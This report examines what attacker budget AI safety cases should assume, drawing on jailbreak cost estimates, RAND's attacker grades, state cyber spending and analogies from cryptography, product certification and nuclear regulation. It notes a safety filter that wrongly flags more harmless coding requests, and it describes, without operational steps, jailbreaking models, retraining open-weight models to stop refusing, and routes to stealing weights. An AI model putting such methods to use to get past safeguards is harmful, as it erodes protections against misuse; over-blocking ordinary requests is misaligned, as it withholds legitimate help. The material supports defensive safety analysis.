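# How much attacker effort an AI safety argument should assume

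## What an assumed attacker budget is

An assumed attacker budget is the most money, people, skill, time, computing power and prior access that someone making a safety argument assumes an attacker will use. AI companies use safeguards to stop their most capable models from giving dangerous help. These include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts that keep asking for such help. A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs a statement of how well the safeguards work. A claim that they cannot be bypassed is incomplete unless it includes the assumed attacker budget.

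Without a budget, the claim is, as far as anyone can tell, false for every model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has examined. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, the techniques that get past safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombines known tricks into new attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It calculated that an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend $58 to find a reliable jailbreak for Grok 4.5. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that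 finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

No test can establish that even the best-defended model has no vulnerabilities. A team that attacks for a thousand hours and fails still can't be certain about the next hour. Its failure supports a narrower claim about attackers who are roughly as skilled as the testers and work for roughly as long. Cryptographers ran into the same difficulty with codes. *On the Semantic Security of NTRU* (2025), which also serves as an introduction to cryptography, starts with the obvious definition, that a scheme is secure if no adversary can break it, and then shows that this definition is of little use until someone specifies the adversary's power. A scheme may withstand every attacker whose computing time grows modestly (polynomially) with the length of the message, but be broken by one whose computing time may grow exponentially.

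### The vocabulary of a safety argument

A company would make this kind of claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant and splits one broad claim into smaller ones that people can check. Any safety case relies on a threat model, a description of who may attack, what they want, what they can do and how much they can spend. The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant subject and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

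Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which people are paid or invited to attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the purpose of red teaming as estimating how much effort malicious users would need to evade the safeguards. This estimate is more useful to a decision-maker than a count of blocked prompts.

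A red team's most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most dangerous requests in a subject area. Definitions vary. Clymer and colleagues require a method that anyone can apply mechanically and that yields the same answers as unrestricted access would. FAR.AI requires only that the method succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Two reports of "no universal jailbreak found" can therefore describe different results.

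Filters and account bans work only on requests that pass through the company's own computers, so they don't stop someone who has the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A thief also avoids all of the monitoring and nearly all of the cost of building a model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

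### The general form of the claim

With a budget attached, the claim about safeguards becomes: for every attacker whose resources do not exceed *B*, the chance of success within a year is at most *p*. Write *S*(*B*) for the best chance of success that any attacker with resources up to *B* can reach in that year. The safety argument then asserts that

*S*(*B*) ≤ *p*.

Extra resources cannot reduce an attacker's best chance of success, because the attacker can leave them unused. So *S* never falls as *B* grows, and a dispute about the right budget is about which point on this curve to use.

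Cryptographers call this approach concrete security. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) defined an encryption scheme's "advantage function" as the most by which any adversary with stated resources can beat guessing when trying to break the scheme. In practice, according to *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* (2025), practitioners fix in advance the largest resource they will allow the adversary, *t*<sub>max</sub>, and the largest chance of success they will tolerate, *ε*<sub>max</sub>. They then check that an adversary limited to *t*<sub>max</sub> has a chance of success below *ε*<sub>max</sub>. These two limits correspond to *B* and *p*, respectively.

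A claim of this form is less certain for AI safeguards than it is in cryptography. Bellare and colleagues could prove their bounds for all adversaries, given a strong enough underlying cipher. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's safeguards, so a claim about "every attacker" relies on the results of a few dozen or a few hundred testers, plus a judgement that real attackers with the same resources would do no better.

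Using the formula requires two further choices. The first is what counts as success. Getting a single forbidden answer is a much smaller success than getting working help with every step of an attack, so the UK AI Security Institute's recommended procedure begins with developers stating what they require their safeguards to achieve. The second is whether *p* applies to one attacker or to all of them together. RAND notes that its own estimates are for single operations, and that the overall likelihood of a success is higher when many attempts are likely. If each of a hundred attackers independently has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Clymer and colleagues account for this by limiting the total harm expected from the assistant, so the calculation has to include the number of people trying.

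### What the budget is made of

In this report, *B* is a list of five resources rather than a single number: money, people and skill, time, computing power, and prior access. RAND names funding, expertise, size of workforce, existing access to the target organisation and infrastructure, but deliberately combines them into a single five-grade scale to make comparison easier.

A dollar figure alone can't describe an attacker's budget, because money doesn't buy all the other resources at a fixed rate. An attacker can rent computing power by the hour, hire contractors, and bribe people for access. Patience is harder to buy. An agent who takes a job at an AI company to steal from it needs months or years to earn trust. Placing ten agents doesn't shorten the wait for any of them, and it raises the odds that someone notices. Similarly, in 2000 Bellare and colleagues counted an adversary's computing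 time separately from the number of messages it could get encrypted or decrypted, because genuine samples are typically harder to obtain than computation.

An attacker's time can be measured in hours worked and in days elapsed. In the Clymer example, the developer retrains the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Ten people can put a total of seventy hours into an attack before the next update, while one person needs more than a week to work the same number of hours and may see a promising approach stop working several times.

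Attacker skill can also be divided into different kinds. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking scores expertise in computer security separately from expertise in manipulating language models. A skilled jailbreaker who knows little about security may extract ten pieces of attack code, two of which work, and be unable to tell which two.

"Resources do not exceed *B*" therefore has to hold for every entry on the list. An attacker with $5,000 and a staff badge exceeds a budget of $1 million and no inside access, because the badge gives them inside access.

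### Three kinds of attack

Which entry matters most depends on what the attacker is trying to do, and three cases recur in the debate.

The first is misuse through a company's interface, where the attacker sends requests as any customer would. Access costs almost nothing, and the scarce resource is skilled time. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that extracting help with biological misuse took five hours, while extracting other harmful content took ten minutes. He also said that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, in line with the Institute's published figure of a fortyfold difference in expert effort between two models released half a year apart. Account bans can also be measured in time. In the Clymer example, the developer lets banned testers continue and adds to their recorded time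 the hours that a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

Prior access and capable people are the limiting resources in stealing model weights. RAND catalogued 38 ways to get at weights, including exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. Some of the equipment is cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an outsider full remote control of a computer, but somebody still has to get it plugged into the right machine and then move from that machine to wherever the weights are. That takes people who can carry out several such steps in a row without raising an alarm.

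An attacker who alters published weights already has what a thief would have to steal, because anyone may download and change an open-weight model. The developer has no account to ban and cannot update copies that people have already saved. RAND leaves such models out of its study because securing particular copies of them has no value. Elapsed time hardly matters, since the attacker can work unobserved for as long as it takes. The attacker still needs the computing power and know-how to retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then to run it. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about fifteen times easier to compromise than closed ones.

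### What a wrong budget costs

If the assumed budget is too low, the argument can be sound and still protect nobody, because the attackers who matter can spend more than *B*. FAR.AI's prices, for example, assume a low-effort attacker who runs the toolkit and uses what it finds. When the researchers allowed for real jailbreaking expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks against some models rose about tenfold. A company that quoted the $14,000 figure as its protection against experts would be misusing it, because FAR.AI did not estimate the price for experts. A safety case with a modest budget therefore also needs a claim about attackers who exceed it. Clymer and colleagues claim that the assistant creates risk of the relevant kind only by helping novices. If that is false, even a correct analysis of novices with $30,000 would not support the conclusion.

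Setting the budget too high causes a different problem. At the extreme, the attacker always wins. *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025) describes this problem in the related field of software protection. An attack model that ignores effort in effect gives the attacker infinite time, so the attacker succeeds at every step. Protections are meant to delay attackers, so such a model cannot be used to rank them, and its designers had to add effort before they could choose between protections.

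The verdict on FAR.AI's four models also depends on the assumed budget. At $10, all of them pass. At $1,000, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail (Gemini broke for under $300), while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hold. At $1 billion, it would be reckless to vouch for any of them, so a regulator who judged only at that level would have no reason to prefer the strongest to the weakest. A developer would also have no reason to pay for improvement, since a safeguard a hundred times harder to break would receive the same verdict.

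One such dispute arose in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep jailbreaks either narrow or "very expensive to produce", and it had never promised that there were none. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched the model off for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the reported reason for the ban was a warning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

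Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that, in its own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators held every company to that standard. The government lifted the order on June 30. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the models returned with a new filter that, by Anthropic's count, stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

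Most of what is public about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it look minor, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. So it is hard to know which standard the officials applied. If it was that nobody may find any bypass, the assumed budget was unlimited, and a model that withstood thousands of hours of expert attack would fail, just as one that can be broken for $58 would. If officials had a particular attacker and harm in mind, stating them would have let others check whether the Amazon report came close to that threat. Anthropic also did not say what sum it meant by "very expensive", and whether $14,000 would qualify depends on who is likely to attack.

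## Who might attack and what they can spend

RAND's study of stolen model weights sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study on the theft of research methods, reused the definitions unchanged. In condensed form they are:

| Grade | People | Skill | Time | Money | Prior access and infrastructure |
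|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional knowledge of information security | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3, crime syndicates | 10 | Experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
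| OC3, insiders | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access, such as a senior researcher has |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 | Experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top states | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | As OC4, with access built up over decades |

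The figures are rough upper limits. The labels only suggest who might fit each grade, and if a label conflicts with its definition, RAND tells readers to follow the definition. Each grade includes everything the lower grades can do, so an argument that covers OC4 must also cover lower-grade attackers, such as a disgruntled senior researcher.

The spending ceiling rises unevenly between grades, by a factor of 10 from OC1 to OC2, 100 to OC3, 10 to OC4 and 100 to OC5. An operation costing $50 million therefore counts as OC5, and a claim about OC4 does not cover it. The OC4 budget of $10 million, spread over 100 people for a year, comes to $100,000 each, which would pay their salaries and little else. Only an organisation that already owns the tools could run such an operation.

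According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND's OC5 category covers only the handful of operations that matter most to those states.

### How RAND drew the lines

RAND interviewed 32 experts and drew up the grades in consultation with them. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. RAND describes the boundaries between grades as thresholds along a continuum. It does not derive the dollar figures from the accounts of past operations, so $10 million and $1 billion are best read as orders of magnitude that experienced people found reasonable.

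RAND used the experts' feedback mainly to score its 38 ways of getting at weights. Each score, from 1 to 5, rates how likely a single operation of a given grade would be to carry out that method against an average technology company. RAND showed the experts its provisional scores, collected their corrections, and then held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The published scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, excluding any opinion that a known attack contradicted.

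The experts agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. RAND reports no such comparison for where the grades should begin and end. Answers varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals that equipment leaks, and on access to large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know of). Few attackers use either method, and those who do keep quiet about it, which probably explains the variation. RAND scored eight of the 38 methods as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so anyone arguing that a system would stop a state has to judge those eight correctly despite this uncertainty.

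For the later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts in 2025, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco. They asked for yes-or-no ratings and converted the totals to a five-point scale. The experts rated several methods feasible even for OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking staff. These methods work because defenders make mistakes, so a careless company can have a high chance of loss even if the attacker has only $1,000. Assuming a larger budget would then add little to the estimated risk.

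### What states can spend

The public figures RAND cites for states measure several different things. For the United States, it cites 231 operations by spy agencies in 2011 and a 2020 budget of at least $3.7 billion for the Defense Department's cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training. The budget figure comes from a news article about a request, so actual spending may have differed.

Dividing the budget by the count gives about $16 million per operation, which means very little because the two figures are nine years apart and concern different agencies. The budget is more useful for checking whether a state could afford what RAND describes. A hundred OC4 operations a year, each at its upper limit, would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. If the "handful" of OC5 operations were five, each lasting four years, they would need another 5,000 people and $1.25 billion a year. The total of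 $2.25 billion a year fits within the American budget, which makes the grades plausible for the United States but doesn't show what any real operation cost.

For China, the usual figure is the number of hackers. RAND says that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied a workforce of more than 175,000. According to The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’*, Wray told Congress in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of that staff worked only on China. The 175,000 figure is an inference from that ratio and assumes about 3,500 FBI cyber staff. Wray made the claim while asking for 192 more cyber posts.

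Other headcounts for China cover different groups. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a talent pipeline reaching "into the hundreds of thousands", but that includes universities, research institutes and militia units. Straight Arrow News' *Outnumbered* cites experts who put the whole Chinese intelligence apparatus at up to 600,000 people, most of whom presumably do no hacking. None of these figures measures how many people China could put on one target.

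North Korea's figure is an inference too. RAND reports an allegation that the regime spends 10% to 20% of its military budget, or $400 million to $800 million, on cyber operations, citing a 2015 BBC interview with a defector. At $10 million each, that would buy 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year. North Korea also earns money from hacking. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimated in its annual threat assessment that thefts of cryptocurrency and other financial crimes bring in at least $1 billion a year. According to New Kerala's *US Intel Warns*, ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that North Korea "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025 alone. Most of this income may go to weapons programmes, but with so much coming in, a shortage of cash is unlikely to stop an operation that the regime wants.

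Staffing figures for individual operations are easiest to find at OC1, the bottom of the scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, gives two examples of invoice fraud at this level. One man redirected $470,000 by posing as an employee of a construction company, and a California couple redirected $2.8 million. For state operations, investigators can usually measure the damage but not how many people were involved. The FBI could count the 260,000 devices in one hack linked to the Chinese state (also mentioned by Straight Arrow News), but that count is little help in estimating how many people did the work. Indictments help somewhat. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that the United States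 indicted or sanctioned people and companies tied to three Chinese hacking groups in early 2025. A list of defendants gives a minimum, since it includes only the people prosecutors could identify.

Newer official assessments compare states' cyber capabilities but don't estimate their spending. ODNI calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks, and says that both China and Russia are still developing their best attack capabilities. Its cyber section gives no staffing or budget for any operation. According to SQ Magazine's summary of its 2025 annual report, the Dutch military intelligence service thinks China has probably drawn level with the United States in offensive cyber operations. Ferren, Segal and Doshi likewise judge in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, that China's hacking apparatus rivals the American one in sophistication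 and scale. If they are right, the US budget is a better guide to Chinese resources than any of the headcounts.

However, a country with 175,000 hackers cannot simply divide them into 175 OC5-quality teams, because OC5 requires people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to assemble enough experts to run sophisticated attacks at scale.

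### Problems with a single scale

A syndicate of ten professional criminals has more money, people and hacking skill than one senior researcher, but the researcher has better access, so neither is simply the stronger attacker. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the necessary measures overlap only partly. RAND therefore recommends the measures for both, and scores each attack method according to whichever OC3 attacker is best at it. A company that has hardened its network but lets hundreds of employees copy the weights has met only the part of the requirement that concerns syndicates. "Secure against OC3" is clearer as two claims, one about syndicates and one about insiders.

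Some attackers combine the two. ODNI reports that North Korea places workers with false credentials at unwitting companies, and that its growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended targets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it has been, and expects to remain, a target of people "seeking employment under false identities". OC4 fits such a person better than OC3, even if they look like an ordinary junior employee, because a state supplies the tools, the instructions and possibly the other members of the team. An employer looking for signs of a grudge would probably miss them.

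The scale also leaves out which country the company is in. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically. A domestic service with a modest budget might be able to order a company to give it access to the weights.

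The grades describe operations, but people usually ask about groups. Murray and colleagues therefore call an attacker an OC3 actor if OC3 is the most they would attempt. Their examples are the ransomware groups LockBit and Cl0p at OC3, Russia's Sandworm and China's Volt Typhoon at OC4, and APT10, another Chinese group, at OC5. A state group may still send crude phishing emails, though, and that operation could be OC2.

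The line between criminals and states isn't always clear either. Kozy (2022) told a US congressional commission that China's Ministry of State Security ignores contract hackers' crimes for profit in exchange for the intelligence they collect. He also said the ministry hoards exploits, which are tools that take advantage of software flaws. A hacker who steals for profit with a criminal's resources could therefore have much better ones when working for the state.

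The most serious weakness is that public knowledge of attackers comes largely from attacks that somebody detected. Most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND tried to correct for this by accepting a few methods on the word of several experts, without public evidence. Agencies still detect and deal with only a limited portion of Chinese operations, according to SQ Magazine's summary of the Dutch report. Ferren and colleagues say the United States and its private partners have limited insight into the scope and methods of those operations.

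Headcounts, by contrast, are more likely to exaggerate how many hackers a state has, because officials often present them when they want more money. This exaggeration doesn't offset the gap in detection, which hides how good the best hackers are and matters more for an OC5 claim. Someone using the scale who discounts Wray's ratio should still assume that the best attackers have methods nobody outside their own service has seen.

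### People who want a model's help

The OC grades fit theft better than misuse because they rate skill in information security. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs laboratory skills and knowledge of how to get past the model's safeguards. This makes the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case hard to grade. The novice's budget of up to $30,000 can exceed the OC2 budget, but their lack of expertise suggests OC1 or lower.

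Still, the money column allows a rough comparison with FAR.AI's jailbreak prices for low-effort attackers. An OC1 budget would be enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5, but an OC2 budget would be less than the probable minimum for Claude Fable 5. An OC2 professional who is good at jailbreaking might need far less money.

How many such people exist is harder to say than what each could spend. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the SaferAI team breaks risk down into four factors:

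expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes are poorly known. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, in two rounds with a discussion in between, how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario. The answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a headcount has no such limit, but the variation still affects the result. Suppose that between 100 and 10,000 people a year might seriously try to misuse a model, and that each would make between one and ten attempts. These numbers are invented, but the range is not absurd. The total would be between 100 and 100,000 attempts a year. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, the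 expected number of successes is between one in a thousand years and one every year.

Cybercrime is the best-documented case, but it gives only indirect evidence of how long attackers persist. ODNI says that ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, are moving to faster attacks in higher volume. This suggests that many criminals would rather find an easier victim than spend months on a hard one. A person with a political or personal reason to cause mass harm may not behave this way. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full use of a model's dangerous capabilities, through either a jailbreak or an altered open-weight model, and do not estimate how long anyone would keep trying to get past its safeguards.

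RAND puts "well-resourced" terrorist organisations in OC3, with up to ten professionals and $1 million. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, named al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, ISIS-K in South Asia and ISIS in Syria as among the groups most likely to be plotting attacks abroad. She said that ISIS in Syria is probably trying to recruit from hundreds of former detainees and thousands of women and children linked to the group. These figures don't show how many of the possible recruits have scientific training or would turn to an AI model. ODNI's section on weapons of mass destruction covers state programmes.

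The evidence supports only a loose estimate. A lone misuser might spend days or weeks and up to about $10,000, with real skill in at most one relevant field. An organised group might spend months and up to $1 million, with several kinds of specialist. Lone misusers surely far outnumber organised groups, but no source here supports a number for either. The skill estimate may soon be out of date, since *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI can now make up for much of what a beginner lacks.

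### Placing an attacker on the scale

RAND advises readers to pick the grade that best fits an operation and adjust for any differences. A stricter rule is better for a safety argument, because a claim about a grade covers an attacker only if each of the attacker's resources is within that grade's limits. The procedure has five steps.

1. Describe one operation, with its target and what would count as success.
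2. Write down the people, skill, time, money and prior access that the attacker could commit to it. Mark each figure as a budget, a headcount claim or an inference.
3. For each resource, find the lowest grade that covers it. The highest of these five grades is the provisional answer.
4. Ask whether the prize would justify spending that much. If it clearly would not, lower the grade for this operation and give the reason.
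5. Change the least reliable figure by a factor of ten. If the grade changes, report both.

The table applies the first three steps to a LockBit affiliate, which is a criminal crew that carries out attacks with LockBit's ransomware, and to China's Ministry of State Security. In both cases, the target is the weights of a leading model. The affiliate's figures for people and money come from Murray and colleagues, who base them on RAND's definition of OC3.

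| Resource | LockBit affiliate | Ministry of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 10 (inference): OC3 | More than 1,000 (inference from a headcount claim): OC5 |
| Skill | Experienced, adapts some of its own tools: OC3 | Large stock of exploits, probably including unknown ones: OC4 or OC5 |
| Time | Months (inference): OC3 | Years (inference): OC5 |
| Money | About $1 million (inference): OC3 | No public budget, OC5 if spending is near the American level (inference) |
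| Prior access | Attack infrastructure, none to the target: OC3 | State powers, possibly recruited or planted staff: OC4 or OC5 |
| Provisional grade | OC3 | OC5 |

The fourth step matters most for the crew. Murray and colleagues assume that the crew collects about $100,000 on average from a small company, so it would lose money if it spent $1 million on each victim. Its everyday attacks may be only OC2, which is where RAND puts capable groups when their attacks are untargeted or low priority. Stolen weights could be worth much more than an ordinary ransom, so an operation to steal them stays at OC3. Bribing an employee wouldn't change the grade, because OC3 already includes insiders. If the crew worked for a state that supplied exploits and legal cover, the operation would belong in OC4.

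On the fifth step, the ministry probably has enough hackers for an OC5 operation. The figure of 175,000 covers the whole country and may be badly wrong, but even if the true number were a tenth of that, the ministry would need only 6% of them. It is less clear whether the target would be a high enough priority, because the ministry will mount OC5 operations against only a few targets and would make an OC4 effort against less important ones.

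Some evidence suggests that AI companies are high-priority targets. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In September, three US agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Distillation can work through the ordinary customer interface, so the warning is better evidence of motive than of any attempt to break in. It does not settle whether a given company's weights are among the few top priorities. A company that argues only from OC4 assumes they are not, and its safety case should state that assumption.

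## Four rules for setting the budget

RAND's grades describe attackers of different strengths, but a company must still decide which of them its safety argument should cover. Older fields have settled the same question in four ways. Product testers start from the resources an attacker has, and economists start from what the target is worth to the attacker. Nuclear regulators ask how much protection a private company can reasonably provide. Cryptographers try to make an attack require more computation than anyone could ever carry out.

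### What the attacker has

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Its evaluators use a manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), to score the effort each attack takes. The points total is called the attack potential. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a guide by the testing company atsec, the manual has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045:2022, and most new evaluations have had to use it since July 2024.

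| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

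A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 20 to 24 is High, and 25 or more is Beyond High.

Suppose one expert needs a month to break a product. The expert has restricted knowledge, meaning documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and specialised equipment, such as hundreds of linked computers. With unlimited access to the product, the attack scores 17 (4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for equipment), which is Moderate. If the expert needs several weeks of access and might be noticed, the window of opportunity is moderate, and the total rises to 21, which is High.

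To set the budget, the developer lists every attack that the product must withstand, scores each one, and claims resistance at the level of the highest score. An evaluator then looks for attacks that work. If the developer claims the product resists High attackers and a 21-point attack succeeds, the product fails, because it has shown resistance only to Moderate ones.

The method helps people who disagree about a total see which factor they disagree about. However, adding up points treats the resources as interchangeable. Common Criteria accepts that they are only partly interchangeable and that its values are "not mathematically proven". A layman with public information, ordinary equipment and more than six months scores 19, more than the expert's 17, but few people would expect the layman to be the greater danger to a well-designed product. A safety argument avoids this problem if it requires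 every resource to stay within its own limit, as in the definition of *B*.

The table also has no row for money or for the number of people. A job that needs 2,000 hours of expert work, public knowledge and ordinary equipment would take one expert about a year, for a score of 25, which is Beyond High. Fifty experts in the same field could finish it in a week, and the score would fall to 7, which is Basic. This omission may be tolerable for a smart card if few attackers can assemble fifty specialists, but it would be a serious error for a target that interests a state.

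Scores also go out of date. Common Criteria points out that once somebody distributes an easy-to-use attack tool, other attackers may need little expertise. If a layman with such a tool could replace the expert in the first example, the attack's score would drop from 17 points (Moderate) to 11 (Enhanced-Basic), with no change to the product.

### What the target is worth

Common Criteria treats motivation as part of attack potential but gives it no points. The value of an asset is subjective, so evaluators can't easily turn it into a measure of how hard somebody will try. An economist would make the attempt anyway, starting from the assumption that a rational attacker spends money only while

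chance of success × gain > cost.

In the notation used earlier, the assumed budget is the largest *B* for which *S*(*B*) × *G* is at least *B*, where *G* is what success is worth to the attacker. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal crew has $1 million and could sell a model's stolen weights for $5 million. Its chance of getting them depends on how much it spends.

| Spending | Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected profit |
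|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| $300,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| $600,000 | 12% | $600,000 | $0 |
| $1 million | 14% | $700,000 | −$300,000 |

Of these four options, the crew does best by spending $300,000. A cautious defender would assume $600,000, because a crew that slightly overestimates its chances might spend that much. Both figures are below the $1 million the crew has. Even a defender who knows nothing about the crew's chances can cap the assumed budget at the $5 million prize, since nobody who wants a profit would spend more than the prize is worth.

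The budget also depends on the defence. If the company halves every chance of success in the table, an attacker who spends $300,000 can expect to lose $50,000, and only the cheapest option is still profitable. The company therefore has to recalculate the budget whenever its security changes, and it can't use the lower budget to justify removing the measures that lowered it.

The attacker's gain is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on who the attacker is. The reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 might approximate what its weights would save a rival developer, but a gang with no buyer would get almost nothing for them. An attacker may also gain more by selling to many people. No hobbyist would pay $14,000 for a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, but somebody who could sell one to a thousand people at $50 each would take in $50,000.

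Attackers who want something other than money don't fit the formula. Since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first described the attackers that nuclear plants must stop, it has assumed they might be on a suicide mission. It now describes them as willing to "kill or be killed". A person who will die for a cause has already accepted something worse than any fine or prison term. A release of radiation or a biological attack may earn them no money, so an analyst who counted only money would set the budget at zero for the attackers who could do the most damage.

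The formula fails differently for states. A government may want a rival's weights for military reasons, or just to keep up, and it doesn't need to sell anything to justify the expense. If officials consider the weights vital to national survival, *G* is so large that they will accept almost any cost.

These attackers are limited by what they have. A defender can combine the two approaches by assuming the smaller of the attacker's means and the amount the prize would justify. The defender should let the prize lower the budget only when there is good evidence that the attacker wants money.

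### Where public duty begins

A company may be unable to stop an attacker who has the means and the motive. Nuclear regulation therefore divides the defense between private owners and the state. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes the attackers that a plant's owner must be able to defeat. They can attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances, with help from people inside. They may bring vehicle bombs by land or water, use incapacitating agents and mount cyberattacks. Their numbers and exact weapons are secret.

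The commission chose the largest force it believed it could reasonably expect private guards to stop. Its analysts compared the sizes of terrorist groups in hundreds of past attacks, including the few very large ones. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and attacks on protected sites, and other federal agencies reviewed the results. The commission says it does not intend the threat to be a "worst case", since there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine.

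Even with this evidence, people disagreed about how large the attacking force should be. Several commenters on the draft wanted a number comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001. The commission answered that the government's terrorism report for that year listed four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. Anyone who sets a budget per operation also has to decide what counts as one operation.

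Most of the 919 comments concerned attacks from the air, and about 820 favoured steel barriers, or something similar, around plants. The commission decided that actively stopping an aircraft requires military weapons, which private guards may not own, so the job belongs to the armed forces and aviation security. Plant owners still had to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

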